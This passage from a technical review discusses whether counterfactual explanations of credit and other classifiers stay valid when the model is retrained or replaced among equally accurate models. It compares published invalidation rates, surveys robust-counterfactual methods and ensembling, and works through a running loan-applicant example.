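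A plausible reason is that a linear model cannot represent interactions, such as education mattering more for experienced workers. It has to spread the effect over separate features, however much data it is trained on. The logistic regression was also less accurate, at 79.2% against 81.8 to 82.7% for the tree ensembles, so a developer might have had good reason to prefer the trees.

Thackshanaramana attributes the gap entirely to the type of model, because two versions of the tree ensemble XGBoost with different seeds gave identical rankings. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the two versions were probably the same model. For neural networks, the type of model explains much less of the gap. The correlation was below 0.5 in 34% of comparisons between two networks, not far from the 40 to 49% for models of different types.

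Some of the variation in Shapley values comes from sampling, which programs use to estimate the values because exact ones usually take too long to compute. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, separated this variation from the effect of retraining by retraining the model in some runs and only repeating the sampling in others. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on data sets with fewer than 1,000 records, while sampling changed them more on data sets with about 45,000. Brunet and colleagues had avoided variation from sampling by using the same samples for every model.

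Retraining plays a smaller role on large data sets, as one would expect if part of the multiplicity is statistical. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* reports that *Can we Agree?* (2023) also found that explanations become more stable as the training data grow.

The latter study trained 100 networks for each setting and separately varied the starting weights, the order of the training data, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. On tabular data, varying the starting weights usually produced the fewest near-equivalent models, but those models disagreed most, both in their predictions and in which features influenced those predictions. The number of near-equivalent models is therefore a poor guide to how much their explanations differ.

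### Averaging over good models

Breiman suggested combining many competing models, which often improves accuracy and makes the result less sensitive to small changes in the data. But *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) argues that this may only replace the choice among models with a choice among combinations, because many combinations may fit equally well. For example, averaging f and g gives a third scorer with weights of 0.9 and 1.1. Its nearest counterfactual for the applicant is about (5.02, 2.25), which f approves and g rejects.

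Averaging can also hide how the models differ. Bensmail simulated researchers who fit models over a range of penalty strengths, average the importance of each gene and report the top 50. The averaged list shared 41 of its genes with a single fitted model, but the choice of where to centre the range largely determined which model that was. None of the 50 simulated reports that used a conventional range included HMGCS2.

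*Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) raises the more basic objection that averaging contradictory causal models rarely gives the right answer when they all fit the data. In the epidemic example, if people halved their contacts, infections would grow at a rate of 0.05 under one model and shrink at 0.15 under the other. The average is a decline of 0.05, which neither model predicts.

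## How often does an explanation fail when the model is retrained or replaced?

The explanation (5, 2) leads to approval under f but not under the equally accurate scorer g. To measure how often such failures occur, researchers compute counterfactuals for one model, train other models for the same task, and calculate the share of counterfactual inputs that these models reject, called the invalidation rate. For explainers that don't account for other models, published rates range from 0 to 100%.

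### Moving between linear models and random forests

Pawelczyk and colleagues made the first systematic study of this question in 2020. They used two credit data sets, Give Me Some Credit and HELOC, which holds records of applicants for home-equity credit. For each data set, they computed counterfactuals from a linear model or a random forest and tested them on about 20 linear models and ten forests. They allowed a difference in error of up to five percentage points, more than the 1 to 3 points that Hsu and colleagues consider typical.

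Two of the three explainers looked for the closest approved input. The third used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct records, to search among inputs that resemble real applicants. Its counterfactuals remained valid more often in almost every comparison. All three explainers could still fail when the model class changed. On HELOC, the random forests approved fewer than about 15% of the counterfactuals that came from a linear model, while on Give Me Some Credit they approved roughly half or more.

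Late payments are an example of why it helps for a counterfactual to resemble real data. In the Give Me Some Credit data set, the people the model correctly accepts mostly pay on time, and so did the applicants in the autoencoder's counterfactuals. One of the other explainers often left a record of late payments unchanged, because changing something else required less total change. A second model that gives late payments more weight would reject such an applicant. However, the autoencoder's counterfactuals required larger changes on both data sets, measured in percentiles, both in total and on the feature that changed most.

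Pawelczyk and colleagues also proved a limit on the cost of satisfying two classifiers at once:

cost(f, g) ≤ α · 8^(1−γ) · [ error terms for f and g + Δ(f, g) ]^γ

The left side is the average distance from a person whom at least one classifier rejects to the nearest input that both approve. The constants α and γ relate a shortfall in score to distance, and γ is 1 for linear models. The error terms concern mistakes about rejected people. The key term, Δ(f, g), is the average of |f(x) − g(x)| over the people whom f or g rejects.

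For our applicant, the two scores differ by 0.6. The nearest input that both scorers approve is g's counterfactual, (5, 2.5), so satisfying g as well as f adds about 0.4 to the distance. Overall accuracy does not appear directly in the bound, so two classifiers can agree about nearly all accepted customers and still require rejected ones to move much farther to satisfy both. But the bound is only an upper limit on an average, so it can't be used to predict whether a particular applicant's advice will fail.

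### Networks that differ by a seed or one record

Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, studied two changes that most developers would regard as trivial compared with replacing a linear model with a random forest. They computed counterfactuals from one neural network per data set, then trained 100 networks with new random starting weights and another 100 with the same starting weights but one training record missing.

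The table gives the invalidation rates in percent, first with one record missing and then with a new random seed. The first three methods look for close counterfactuals. One, projected gradient descent (PGD), comes from research on adversarial examples and gradually widens the permitted change until the decision flips. The last two methods favour inputs that resemble real data. Of these, Pawelczyk and colleagues had tested the autoencoder.

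| Data set | Smallest total change | Shortest straight line | PGD | Distance plus resemblance | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 41 / 56 | 36 / 56 | 28 / 61 | 25 / 40 | 20 / 35 |
| Taiwanese credit | 30 / 78 | 27 / 72 | 4 / 24 | 29 / 53 | 2 / 20 |
| HELOC | 30 / 43 | 55 / 61 | 4 / 11 | 25 / 34 | 5 / 15 |
| Seizure | too few found | 64 / 77 | 94 / 94 | 48 / 54 | 16 / 11 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 7 / 29 | 48 / 49 | 4 / 9 | 11 / 18 | 0 / 6 |
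| Warfarin dosing | 44 / 35 | 35 / 30 | 10 / 12 | 26 / 25 | 2 / 1 |

On the Seizure data, an average of 94% of PGD's counterfactuals failed even when the networks differed by only one training record. Changing the seed usually caused more failures than removing a record. The autoencoder had the lowest failure rates in most comparisons, but its counterfactuals were 4 to 13 times further from the original inputs than PGD's.

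Data-protection law can require a company to delete a person's data on request. *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) shows that deleting the data of a small, carefully chosen group can invalidate the recourse of many other people.

### Why going further does not always help

One obvious remedy is to send people further past the boundary. With a linear scorer this works: an applicant who reaches a total of 7.5 will still get the loan if the bank raises its threshold from 7 to 7.4. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, derived a formula for this case. Suppose the amounts by which counterfactuals overshoot a straight boundary follow an exponential distribution with mean m, and the new boundary is parallel to the old one but a distance δ further away. The share that fails is then

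1 − e^(−δ/m)

With an average overshoot of 0.1, a shift of 0.1 invalidates 63% of the counterfactuals. Doubling the average overshoot reduces the figure to 39%.

A neural network can have several boundaries. Suppose a network approves totals between 7 and 9 but rejects higher ones, perhaps because its training data included few such applicants. An applicant who goes from a total of 8 to 8.9 moves away from the lower boundary but is then only 0.07 from the upper one. Black and colleagues prove that this can happen even in a network with one hidden layer. Among the networks they consider, distance is a reliable guide in general only for linear ones.

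In their experiments, distance explained at most 6% of the variation in invalidation on five data sets and 17% on the sixth, HELOC. On the Taiwanese credit data, the search for the shortest straight line produced counterfactuals more than three times as far from the original inputs as PGD's, yet they failed three times as often after a change of seed. The search often missed the nearest approved input, since PGD found closer ones on average on four of the six data sets. The invalidation rates therefore depend on the search programs as well as the networks.

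Black and colleagues recommend looking at how the network behaves around the counterfactual. They prefer points where the network gives a confident score and where the score changes slowly with the input. They prove that, if a developer retrains only the last layer, slow change limits how much the network's slopes can shift, although this does not bound the invalidation rate itself. Their method, Stable Neighbor Search, starts from an ordinary counterfactual and looks nearby for the input x′ with the highest value of

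∫₀¹ σ(t · x′) dt

where σ is the network's score between 0 and 1. The integral averages the score along a straight line from an input of all zeros to x′. A high average means that the score rises early on the way to x′ instead of jumping up at the end.

Starting from PGD's counterfactuals, this method reduced the invalidation rate on the Seizure data from 94% to 4% when the model was retrained with one record missing, and to 16% when it was retrained with a new seed. On the other data sets the rate was at most 12%. The more stable counterfactuals were 1.6 to 5.6 times as far from the original inputs as PGD's.

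### Retraining on new data

A lender that updates its model usually has new records as well. Rawal and colleagues trained each type of model on an older data set, computed counterfactuals, and then trained the same type with the same settings on a newer or different data set. They used US bail records from 1978 and 1980, pupils' results from Jordan and Kuwait, and the German credit data before and after a correction. The table gives the invalidation rates, in percent, for Wachter and colleagues' method.

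| Model | Bail, 1978 to 1980 | Schools, Jordan to Kuwait | German credit, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98 | 66 | 4 |
| Linear support vector machine | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Random forest | 0.7 | 76 | 37 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.5 | 57 | 24 |
| Small neural network | 91 | 50 | none found |
| Larger neural network | 0.1 | 30 | 0 |

On the bail data, the second logistic regression rejected nearly every counterfactual from the first, even though both were at least 94% accurate. Causal recommendations could also fail. On the German credit data, those from Karimi and colleagues' method had an invalidation rate of 0% for logistic regression but 96% for random forests. A causal model predicts how an action will change a person's features, but not whether the next classifier will accept them.

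The linear support vector machine, which separates the two groups with a straight boundary, produced failure rates of exactly 0 or 100%. We would expect this if all its counterfactuals lay just past the boundary. If the threshold in our example rises from 7 to 7.1, everyone who aimed for exactly 7 fails, and if it falls to 6.9, nobody does. A simulation by Rawal and colleagues fits this explanation. They shifted the average values of two features without changing the rule that linked them to the outcome. Shifts in one direction caused no failures, while shifts in the other caused more and more, although every model was over 99% accurate.

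Rawal and colleagues attribute the failures to the changed data because they kept the model type and settings the same. For neural networks this inference is doubtful. Black and colleagues found high failure rates after removing a single record from the data, so some of the 91% failure rate on the bail data might have occurred even if Rawal and colleagues had retrained the network on another sample from 1978. The school results are also uncertain because each country contributed fewer than 130 pupils.

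### When the person changes and the model does not

Advice can also go out of date while the classifier stays the same. Suppose the applicant earns one unit more and saves one unit more, as f requires, but a weak job market has meanwhile reduced their usual income by 0.5. Their total is 6.5, so f rejects them. Fixing every feature at a stated value would avoid this problem, just as it avoids uncertainty about the causal graph, but De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) point out in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* that people can rarely control every feature.

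De Toni and colleagues added trends and seasonal swings to three data sets and tested whether advice still worked at progressively later times. Every method included at least a small safety margin, unlike ordinary counterfactuals. On simulated loans, advice that ignored causal relations worked for 92% of people at time step 50, 46% at step 60 and 13% at step 100. The success rate of causal advice for individuals fell from 86% to 7%. The decline was much smaller on census data, where the success rate of non-causal advice fell from 99% to 88%.

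In the loan simulation, income followed a trend, and the methods that ignored time tended to leave income out of their advice. De Toni and colleagues also tried a method that forecasts each person's features before choosing an action. It still worked for 72% of people at step 100, but the standard deviation across ten runs was 41 percentage points. On criminal-justice data, it did worse at late time steps because its forecast underestimated the trend.

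Asking for fresh advice later doesn't solve the problem, because acting on it also takes time. How fast advice expires in practice is unknown. Banks have records of people who apply again, but researchers can seldom get them, so De Toni and colleagues had to invent the trends.

### Why the rates range so widely

Explainers that minimise distance choose points on the decision boundary. If retraining is equally likely to move the boundary either way at such a point, the explanation has a one in two chance of failing, even when the old and new models agree about most people.

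Failure rates well above one half need a further cause. With a straight boundary, a small shift can make everyone's counterfactual fail at once. With a flexible network, the search for a close approved input tends to find places where that network's approval region extends unusually far toward the person. Another network's region probably won't extend as far in the same places. This may have happened on the Seizure data, where PGD's counterfactuals were about six times closer to the original inputs than those from the search for the shortest straight line.

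How often an explanation survives also depends on the size of the model change. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) found that ordinary counterfactuals on breast cancer data survived 96% of the time after a slight disturbance to a network's parameters, but only 50% of the time after retraining from new starting weights. An applicant therefore learns very little from a single survival rate reported without the data set, the explainer and the kind of change.

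### What a rate means for someone who applies again months later

Suppose an applicant spends six months following advice with an invalidation rate of 40%. That rate applies only if the bank replaces f, so if there is an even chance of that, the risk of rejection from a new model is 20%. Changes in the applicant's circumstances add to this risk, as does any failure to follow the advice exactly. The new model may also be trained on data from people who followed the same advice, which greatly reduced acceptance in the college admissions experiment by König and colleagues.

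The average also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. A rate of 40% could mean every applicant faces the same risk, or that some people's advice fails under nearly every new model while other people's is safe. Because the bank puts only one new model into use, the advice may fail for many applicants at once. A bank that tests its advice on one retrained model could see almost no failures, then find that the advice fails for most applicants at the next update. Requiring the advice to work under every model in a set is a harder test. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) found that this requirement can substantially reduce success when the models are diverse, even for a method designed to work under all of them.

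These rates generally assume that the lender chooses its next model without regard to the advice it has given. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that it could instead choose, among equally good models, one that honours that advice. If a randomly drawn model approves a person with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independently drawn models does so is

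1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.4 and k = 10, this is over 99%. But the calculation is for one person, and the lender must use the same model for everyone. When Ganesh and colleagues selected the model under which the most recommendations worked, success rates rose across 36 data sets, mainly where they had been moderate, but some recommendations still failed. The recommendations came from methods designed to withstand model changes, so the gains for ordinary counterfactuals could differ.

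A new model does not make the original explanation false, because that explanation was only about f. But if the new model rejects (5, 2), that undermines the advice to reach it and any claim that (5, 2) would satisfy every good model. An applicant who has spent months reaching (5, 2) may reasonably have taken the explanation as a promise, but in 2020 Pawelczyk and colleagues knew of no legal framework for cases where a model update makes the recommended changes insufficient.

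## Can explanations be made to hold across models, and at what price?

The applicant at (4, 1) can guard against the second scorer, g, by aiming for (5, 2.5), the nearest point that f and g both approve, instead of (5, 2). This requires an extra half unit of savings and raises the distance from 1.41 to 1.80. The applicant could also go further in the direction of f's explanation, raising income and savings by equal amounts, but would then have to reach (5.3, 2.3), which is 1.84 away.

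A robust counterfactual is one chosen to stay valid across a stated set of models. Finding one for two known scoring models is easy, but an adviser rarely knows which model the bank will use next. Methods for finding robust counterfactuals therefore differ mainly in which models they try to cover.

### Which models should a counterfactual survive?

No counterfactual stays valid under every similar model. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (Hamman, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) shows this by copying the current model and reversing its decision only at the counterfactual and immediately around it. The copy treats practically everyone else the same, so its accuracy hardly changes. Any method for making counterfactuals robust therefore has to exclude some similar models.

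One approach is to require that the counterfactual remain valid under small changes to the model's parameters. Kostrzewa and Zięba describe three such methods, including ROAR and RNCE. ROAR looks for a point that stays approved under the worst small change to the weights of a linear model. For a neural network, it first fits a linear approximation around the person's data. RNCE works with the network itself and certifies a point only if it stays approved for all parameter values within a small interval around the current ones.

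The third method, APΔS, draws random networks from such an interval and checks whether they all give the point the desired class. With Kostrzewa and Zięba's settings, each test uses 1,378 networks. If fewer than 99.5% of the networks in the interval gave the point that class, the chance that all 1,378 would do so is below 0.995^1378, or about 0.1%. A point that passes therefore gets the desired class from at least 99.5% of the networks in the interval, with 99.9% confidence.

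Hamman and colleagues object that distance between parameters is a poor measure of how much a model has changed, because a network's parameters can change drastically while its decisions on realistic inputs stay almost the same. They allow any change of parameters, but assume that the new models' scores at each point average out to the old score and vary little where there are plenty of data. They then look at how the current model behaves around the counterfactual. If m is the model's score between 0 and 1, the stability of a point x is the average, over many random points xᵢ close to x, of

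m(xᵢ) − |m(x) − m(xᵢ)|

If a point and its neighbours all score 0.9, the point's stability is 0.9. If its neighbours score only 0.5, the gap of 0.4 is subtracted from their score, and its stability is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The T-Rex method starts from an ordinary counterfactual and moves it until its stability exceeds a threshold.

Hamman and colleagues prove that a sufficiently stable point will probably remain approved under the new model. The proof uses a stricter version of the measure, which requires a limit on how fast the old and new models' scores can change with the input. That limit is often unknown, so their programs use the simpler version above. The assumption that scores average out is also doubtful for ordinary counterfactuals, which tend to lie where the current model's scores are unusually high.

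The method still worked well in experiments, which tested counterfactuals for HELOC applicants on 50 networks with new starting weights. Counterfactuals with the smallest total change averaged a distance of 0.40 and remained valid 39% of the time. T-Rex raised validity to 98% at a distance of 1.02. Using the nearest approved record in the data gave a distance of 1.91 but a validity of only 51%, so neither a long distance nor a realistic endpoint was enough to ensure validity.

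Another approach is to train a sample of alternative models and look for points that get the desired outcome from most of them. BetaRCE does this and estimates a lower limit on the probability that a newly drawn model would also give the point that outcome. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski, 2026) trains 40 models on resampled data, then trains a generative model to learn what real records look like at each level of agreement among the 40. The user sets a minimum level of agreement. For neural networks on HELOC, raising this minimum from 0.7 to 0.9 increased survival from 93% to 98% when the test models were trained on different records, but it also increased the total change from 2.2 to 3.2.

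Agreement here means the average predicted probability of approval. A level of 0.7 can mean that every model gives a probability near 0.7, or that 70% of the models give a probability of 1 and the rest give 0. Agreement among the 40 sampled models may also be of little use if the lender later changes its model in a way that the sample doesn't represent.

### The worst model in the Rashomon set

*ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) aims for explanations that are valid under every model in the Rashomon set. It looks for the nearest point that gets the desired outcome even under the least favourable of these models. This is the same worst-case logic as requiring advice to work under every possible causal graph.

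For a linear model, write θ for the list of weights and θ̂ for the weights of the best model. Turbal and colleagues approximate the Rashomon set by the ellipsoid

½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂) ≤ ε

Here ε is the tolerance that defines the set, and H is the Hessian, a square table of numbers that describes how sharply the loss curves upward as the weights move away from θ̂. The ᵀ denotes the transpose, which turns a column of numbers into a row so the product is a single number. The ellipsoid is exact for squared error but approximate for the logistic loss they use.

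A model with weights θ gives the input x the score θᵀx, the weighted sum of its features. The lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to x follows in three steps:

1. Let v = H^(1/2)(θ − θ̂). In terms of v, the ellipsoid becomes a ball, because the condition above turns into ‖v‖ ≤ √(2ε).
2. The score becomes θ̂ᵀx + vᵀ(H^(−1/2)x). The first part is the best model's score, and only the second part depends on which model in the ball we pick.
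3. The second part is lowest when v points in exactly the opposite direction to H^(−1/2)x and is as long as the ball allows. Its value is then −√(2ε) · ‖H^(−1/2)x‖.

The worst-case score is therefore

θ̂ᵀx − √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x)

H⁻¹ is large in directions where H is small, and in those directions the weights can shift without raising the loss much. The deduction is therefore large for an input whose score depends on a combination of weights that the data constrain only weakly. It also grows with ε, since a larger tolerance admits less favourable models.

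For the scorer f, θ̂ is (1, 1). Suppose ε is 0.02 and H has 25 in both diagonal entries and 24.5 off the diagonal. Moving weight from income to savings then raises the loss much more slowly than increasing both weights does, and g, with weights (0.8, 1.2), lies exactly on the edge of the ellipsoid. At (5, 2) the deduction is 0.62, so the worst-case score is 6.38, just below g's score of 6.4. The nearest point with a worst-case score of 7 is about (5.02, 2.51), at a distance of 1.82. Because g is almost the worst model in the ellipsoid, protecting against all of them requires moving hardly any farther than protecting against g alone.

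Turbal and colleagues prove that the required distance increases with ε except in trivial cases. They also prove that the nearest robust point, measured by straight-line distance, is unique, and that a small error in the person's recorded features moves it by no more than the size of the error.

For neural networks, the method fixes every layer except the last and applies the formula to the last layer's weights. The counterfactual is valid for every network that shares those earlier layers and whose last-layer weights lie in the ellipsoid. A network trained from a new seed has different earlier layers, so the proof does not cover it.

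Turbal and colleagues compared ElliCE with T-Rex using a strict test, in which a counterfactual counted as robust only if every model in a test set gave it the desired outcome. On HELOC, when the test networks differed by random seed, all of ElliCE's counterfactuals passed, at an average distance of 3.53, while 83% of T-Rex's passed, at an average distance of 3.12. When the test networks came from deliberately unfavourable changes to the weights, all of ElliCE's still passed, but their average distance rose to 5.06, and none of T-Rex's passed. The researchers had tuned each method's safety margin on validation data to maximise validity and robustness, so the results show what is possible when a developer can anticipate the kind of change.

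### One test for all methods

Most methods have been tested only against the kind of model change their designers chose, so their published success rates are hard to compare. In September 2026, Kostrzewa and Zięba tested six robust methods and two ordinary ones on the same model changes. They trained five neural networks on each of four data sets: HELOC and three others on breast cancer, diabetes and wine quality. Each method produced one counterfactual for each selected case, with up to 250 cases per network.

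They then changed each network in eight ways, with 25 versions of each:

- new starting weights
- resampling the training records (bootstrap)
- deleting some records
- adding new records
- flipping some labels
- other training settings
- another network size
- small random changes to the parameters

None of these changed networks had played a part in choosing the counterfactuals or tuning the methods.

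The table shows how often counterfactuals that the original network approved remained valid, averaged over all eight kinds of change. Distance is the change in each feature divided by that feature's median absolute deviation, averaged over the features. RBR looks for a point that stays favourable under the worst of many slightly different data distributions. RobX moves a candidate towards a nearby approved training record until the scores around it are high and even enough to pass a threshold.

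| Method | Breast cancer: valid (%) | Distance | HELOC: valid (%) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 67.8 | 1.16 | 52.1 | 0.44 |
| Nearest approved record | 94.8 | 1.55 | 83.1 | 0.86 |
| APΔS | 58.5 | 0.69 | 94.7 | 0.36 |
| RBR | 77.1 | 1.10 | 66.8 | 0.49 |
| ROAR | 94.9 | 1.23 | 92.7 | 0.48 |
| BetaRCE | 97.0 | 1.86 | 97.8 | 0.92 |
| RNCE | 98.5 | 1.57 | 99.2 | 0.95 |
| RobX, moderate threshold | 99.9 | 1.92 | 100.0 | 0.96 |
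| RobX, strict threshold | 100.0 | 2.62 | 100.0 | 1.37 |

For some methods, survival rates differed widely between kinds of change, which the averages don't show. On the breast cancer data, 94% of APΔS's counterfactuals survived small parameter changes, but only 11% survived new starting weights and 16% a different network size. RBR's survival rate ranged from 98% after small parameter changes to 62% after bootstrap retraining. RobX's rate never fell below 99.4% for any kind of change on any data set, and RNCE's never fell below 95%.

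Small parameter changes are an easy test because they barely affect the model's behaviour. They changed 0.95% of the networks' decisions on test data, while bootstrap retraining changed 4.92%, a different network size changed 4.69% and new starting weights changed 4.57%.

On every data set, APΔS gave the closest counterfactuals, and RobX with the strict threshold gave the most distant and most robust ones. On HELOC, even RobX's moderate threshold required more than twice as much change as Wachter and colleagues' method. Raising it to the strict level added over 40% to the distance without visibly improving survival, so too strict a threshold can make people do unnecessary work.

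But more robustness doesn't always require more change. On HELOC, APΔS found counterfactuals that were both closer and far more robust than those from Wachter and colleagues' method. An exact search for the nearest approved point would have found counterfactuals at least as close as APΔS's. Part of the extra change that robustness seems to require therefore depends on how well each program searches.

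RobX's near-perfect record also depends on its settings. Kostrzewa and colleagues tested it on logistic regressions for HELOC, using the lowest threshold that had worked on validation data, and only 43% of its counterfactuals survived retraining. A higher threshold raised survival to 99–100%, but the counterfactuals were then 3.6 times as far from the original inputs. The researchers blame poorly calibrated scores, meaning predicted probabilities that don't match how often the outcome occurs, though the change in threshold clearly mattered too.

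### Why a sound guarantee may not cover retraining

The APΔS certificate covers random networks whose parameters lie within a stated distance of the current ones. A network trained from new starting weights lies outside that range, so the collapse of APΔS on the breast cancer data does not contradict the certificate.

Kostrzewa and Zięba set the range by giving the network ten small updates on reserved records and taking the largest change in any parameter. On the breast cancer data, this was about 0.0075. Independently trained networks made similar decisions but differed from the original by 0.62 to 0.71 on the same measure, at least 80 times as much. On HELOC, the range was about 0.048, more than six times as wide as on the breast cancer data, and APΔS survived retraining much better. One plausible reason for the difference in range is that the breast cancer data had only 57 reserved records,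 against 829 for HELOC, so each update took fewer steps.

Widening the range until it includes retrained networks doesn't solve the problem. When Kostrzewa and Zięba tried this in a small side test on the breast cancer and diabetes data, APΔS found no counterfactual in any of its attempts. A range that wide also contains a vast number of networks that training on the data would never produce, and there may be no point near the person for which nearly all of them give the desired outcome.

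Counterfactuals can also remain valid after retraining for reasons unrelated to a method's certificate. RNCE certified its counterfactuals only against parameter changes of up to 0.005, yet on average 98 to 99% of them remained valid. Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this to how they retrained the networks, and point out that another procedure could invalidate many of the same counterfactuals without breaking the guarantee. A lender that wants to promise lasting advice therefore needs to test the method on the kind of update it plans to make, even if the method provides a certificate.

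### Combining models

A lender can also make explanations more consistent by changing the model, for instance by training many networks and using their average as its classifier. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial data sets, changing only the random seed. They compared feature scores, not counterfactuals, and counted how often the five most important features for a person, and their signs, were the same under two classifiers. On the Give Me Some Credit data set, the median rate of agreement rose from 50% for single networks to 95% for averages of up to 20 networks.

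On HELOC, two single networks almost never agreed on all five features, and it took averages of 12 networks to reach about 40% agreement. Ley and colleagues got the same result from two trained networks by adding variants of them, some with small random changes to their weights and others taken from a path between the two networks along which the loss stays low.

The average is the model that makes the decision, so an explanation of the average is faithful to that model. But agreement between explanations doesn't prove that they are right. When Ley and colleagues increased the random changes to the weights, agreement could keep rising while accuracy fell.

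Taking a vote among the models keeps their individual decisions visible but makes it harder to give advice. In *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity*, Jiang, Rago and colleagues (2025) trained 150 neural networks on each of three data sets and drew groups of 10, 20 or 30. They generated a counterfactual for each person from each network in a group. When they kept every counterfactual from the networks that voted with the majority, nearly always some of them failed under other networks in that majority. When they kept only the counterfactuals that worked under every network in the majority, up to 70% of people received none.

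Their alternative chooses the outcome and the advice together, treating models and counterfactuals as arguments in a debate. Two models conflict if they give the person different decisions, and a model conflicts with a counterfactual that does not change its decision. Each model and its own counterfactual support each other. The method selects the largest group of models and counterfactuals that is free of conflict and can be defended against every challenge from outside the group.

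This can overturn the majority. In one of their examples, three models reject a loan applicant and two approve. The counterfactuals for the first and third rejecting models are invalid under the second, and the second's is invalid under the first. The two approving models have no such conflict, so the applicant gets the loan. The result also depends on ranking the models by accuracy and simplicity, which eliminates some of the rejecting ones. Without the ranking, the first and third rejecting models and their counterfactuals would form a group as large as that of the two approving models.

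Jiang and colleagues prove that their preferred version always returns some advice, and that the advice is valid for every model it selects. With 30 models and no ranking, it was about as accurate as majority voting on the recidivism data, slightly less accurate on HELOC (71.0% against 71.6%), and less accurate on German credit (68.2% against 70.9%). Ranking the models by accuracy gave the best results, but they measured that accuracy on the same people they used for the final test, so the gain is probably overstated.

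A lender would find it hard to justify letting the advice influence the decision, because whether an applicant will repay does not depend on whether several networks' counterfactuals are compatible. The method makes more sense where the models' votes are close and an institution must not reject anyone without offering a workable route to approval.

*Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* (2025) keeps the decision unchanged and specifies in the explanation how many models it holds for. The strongest kind of explanation requires that all the models agree on the original decision and that the counterfactual reverses it in all of them. A weaker kind requires the same initial agreement but a reversal in at least one model. The weakest kind allows the models to disagree initially and requires a reversal only within some group that agreed.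 In the applicant's case, f and g both reject (4, 1). The counterfactual (5, 2.5) is of the strongest kind because it reverses both decisions, while (5, 2) is of the weaker kind because it reverses only f's.

The paper illustrates the difference with three classifiers that all reject a loan. Asking for less than £10,000 would reverse the decision of one of them, while repaying over more than ten years would reverse all three. Each option changes one feature, so by that measure the robust explanation is no further from the original application. A lender can therefore sometimes improve its advice just by choosing, among equally near counterfactuals, the one that works for more models.

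The paper counts the groups of models that agree on the original input and all reverse their decision. Including the empty group, this gives 2 for the smaller loan and 8 for the longer term. When all the models agree at the outset, the count is 2 to the power of the number of models that reverse their decision, so reporting "one of three" or "three of three" would be clearer to an applicant.

### Does a robust counterfactual still explain the decision?

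Suppose the bank used f to reject the applicant and then offers (5, 2.5) as the explanation. The explanation is true, because f would have approved someone with that income and those savings. But f would also have approved them with savings of 2. The extra half unit is included only because of g, which had no part in the decision. Someone who thinks the explanation describes what f requires would wrongly conclude that savings of 2.2 were too low. They might also conclude that savings matter more than income, which is true of g, but f weights them equally.

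This matters most to people who want to contest a decision or audit a model. A robust method tends to avoid peculiarities of the current model, because other models are unlikely to share them. Hamman and colleagues note that some unstable regions arise where the original network has overfitted certain training records, and their measure steers counterfactuals away from such regions. That is sensible when the counterfactual is used as advice, but if a bank's model approves people for claiming two more pets, as in Freiesleben's example, an auditor needs to see the counterfactual that the robust method would discard.

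Some methods do not ensure that a counterfactual is valid for the model being explained. On the wine data, only 73% of ROAR's counterfactuals were valid for the network that Kostrzewa and Zięba were explaining. Of those, 93% remained valid after the network changed, but that figure excludes the 27% that failed at the start. The method based on agreement among 40 models has no term for the explained model, so it does not guarantee validity for that model. In practice, its counterfactuals were valid for the explained model at least 98.8% of the time on average.

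A serious counterargument is that (5, 2.5) is the better answer because it doesn't depend on which model the bank chose. If the bank could just as well have used g, its choice of f was partly an accident, perhaps of a random seed. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* questions whether a counterfactual that changes the decision of only one of several equally good models is justified as an explanation. An applicant who asks why the bank turned them down may want a reason based on their finances and the bank's data, not on an accident of training.

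The argument is persuasive when all the good models reject the applicant, but it fails when they disagree. Suppose someone has income 2 and savings 4.5. Model f scores them 6.5 and rejects them, while g scores them exactly 7 and approves them. The nearest point that both models approve is (2.25, 4.75), which suggests that the person's finances were slightly too weak. But the rejection depended on using f rather than g. A counterfactual that changes only the person's features cannot show this, so an honest explanation would also have to mention g.

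The two sides are partly answering different questions. The nearest counterfactual under f describes what would have changed this decision, and a robust counterfactual describes what would probably satisfy the next model as well. It is a mistake to present a robust counterfactual as an explanation of this decision, even if it is more useful advice. A lender could give both: "We would have approved you with income 5 and savings 2. To allow for changes in our model, aim for savings of 2.5." The applicant could then also see how much more they would need to save because the lender is uncertain about its model.

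It is not obvious that this burden should fall on the applicant. Kostrzewa and colleagues mention a proposal by Ferrario and Loi under which the lender adds counterfactuals it has already issued to the training data for its next model. That model is then more likely to approve applicants who meet the original counterfactual, so they would not need as large a safety margin. But the lender needs control over how the model is trained, and it would be training the model to approve people at (5, 2) before it knows whether such people repay.

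## Can explanations show which factors matter beyond one model?

Counterfactual explanations describe how a model responds to an application, so a lender can't use them to find out whether the people it approves at (5, 2) repay. Similarly, "the model would have approved you if your savings had been higher" doesn't show that savings matter for repayment, because another model that predicts repayment equally well may use other features. Researchers have studied this problem mainly with feature importance scores, but it applies to counterfactuals too.

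### True to the model or true to the data

Suppose the profit on a loan depends equally on income and savings:

profit = 0.5 × income + 0.5 × savings + noise

Profit, income and savings are measured as differences from their averages, and income and savings are each scaled to have a variance of 1. The noise also has a variance of 1, and the correlation between income and savings is 0.9. A model with the true weights has an average squared error of 1.00. A model that gives income a weight of 1 and ignores savings has an error of 1.05. Its error is only slightly higher because people with high incomes usually have high savings too.

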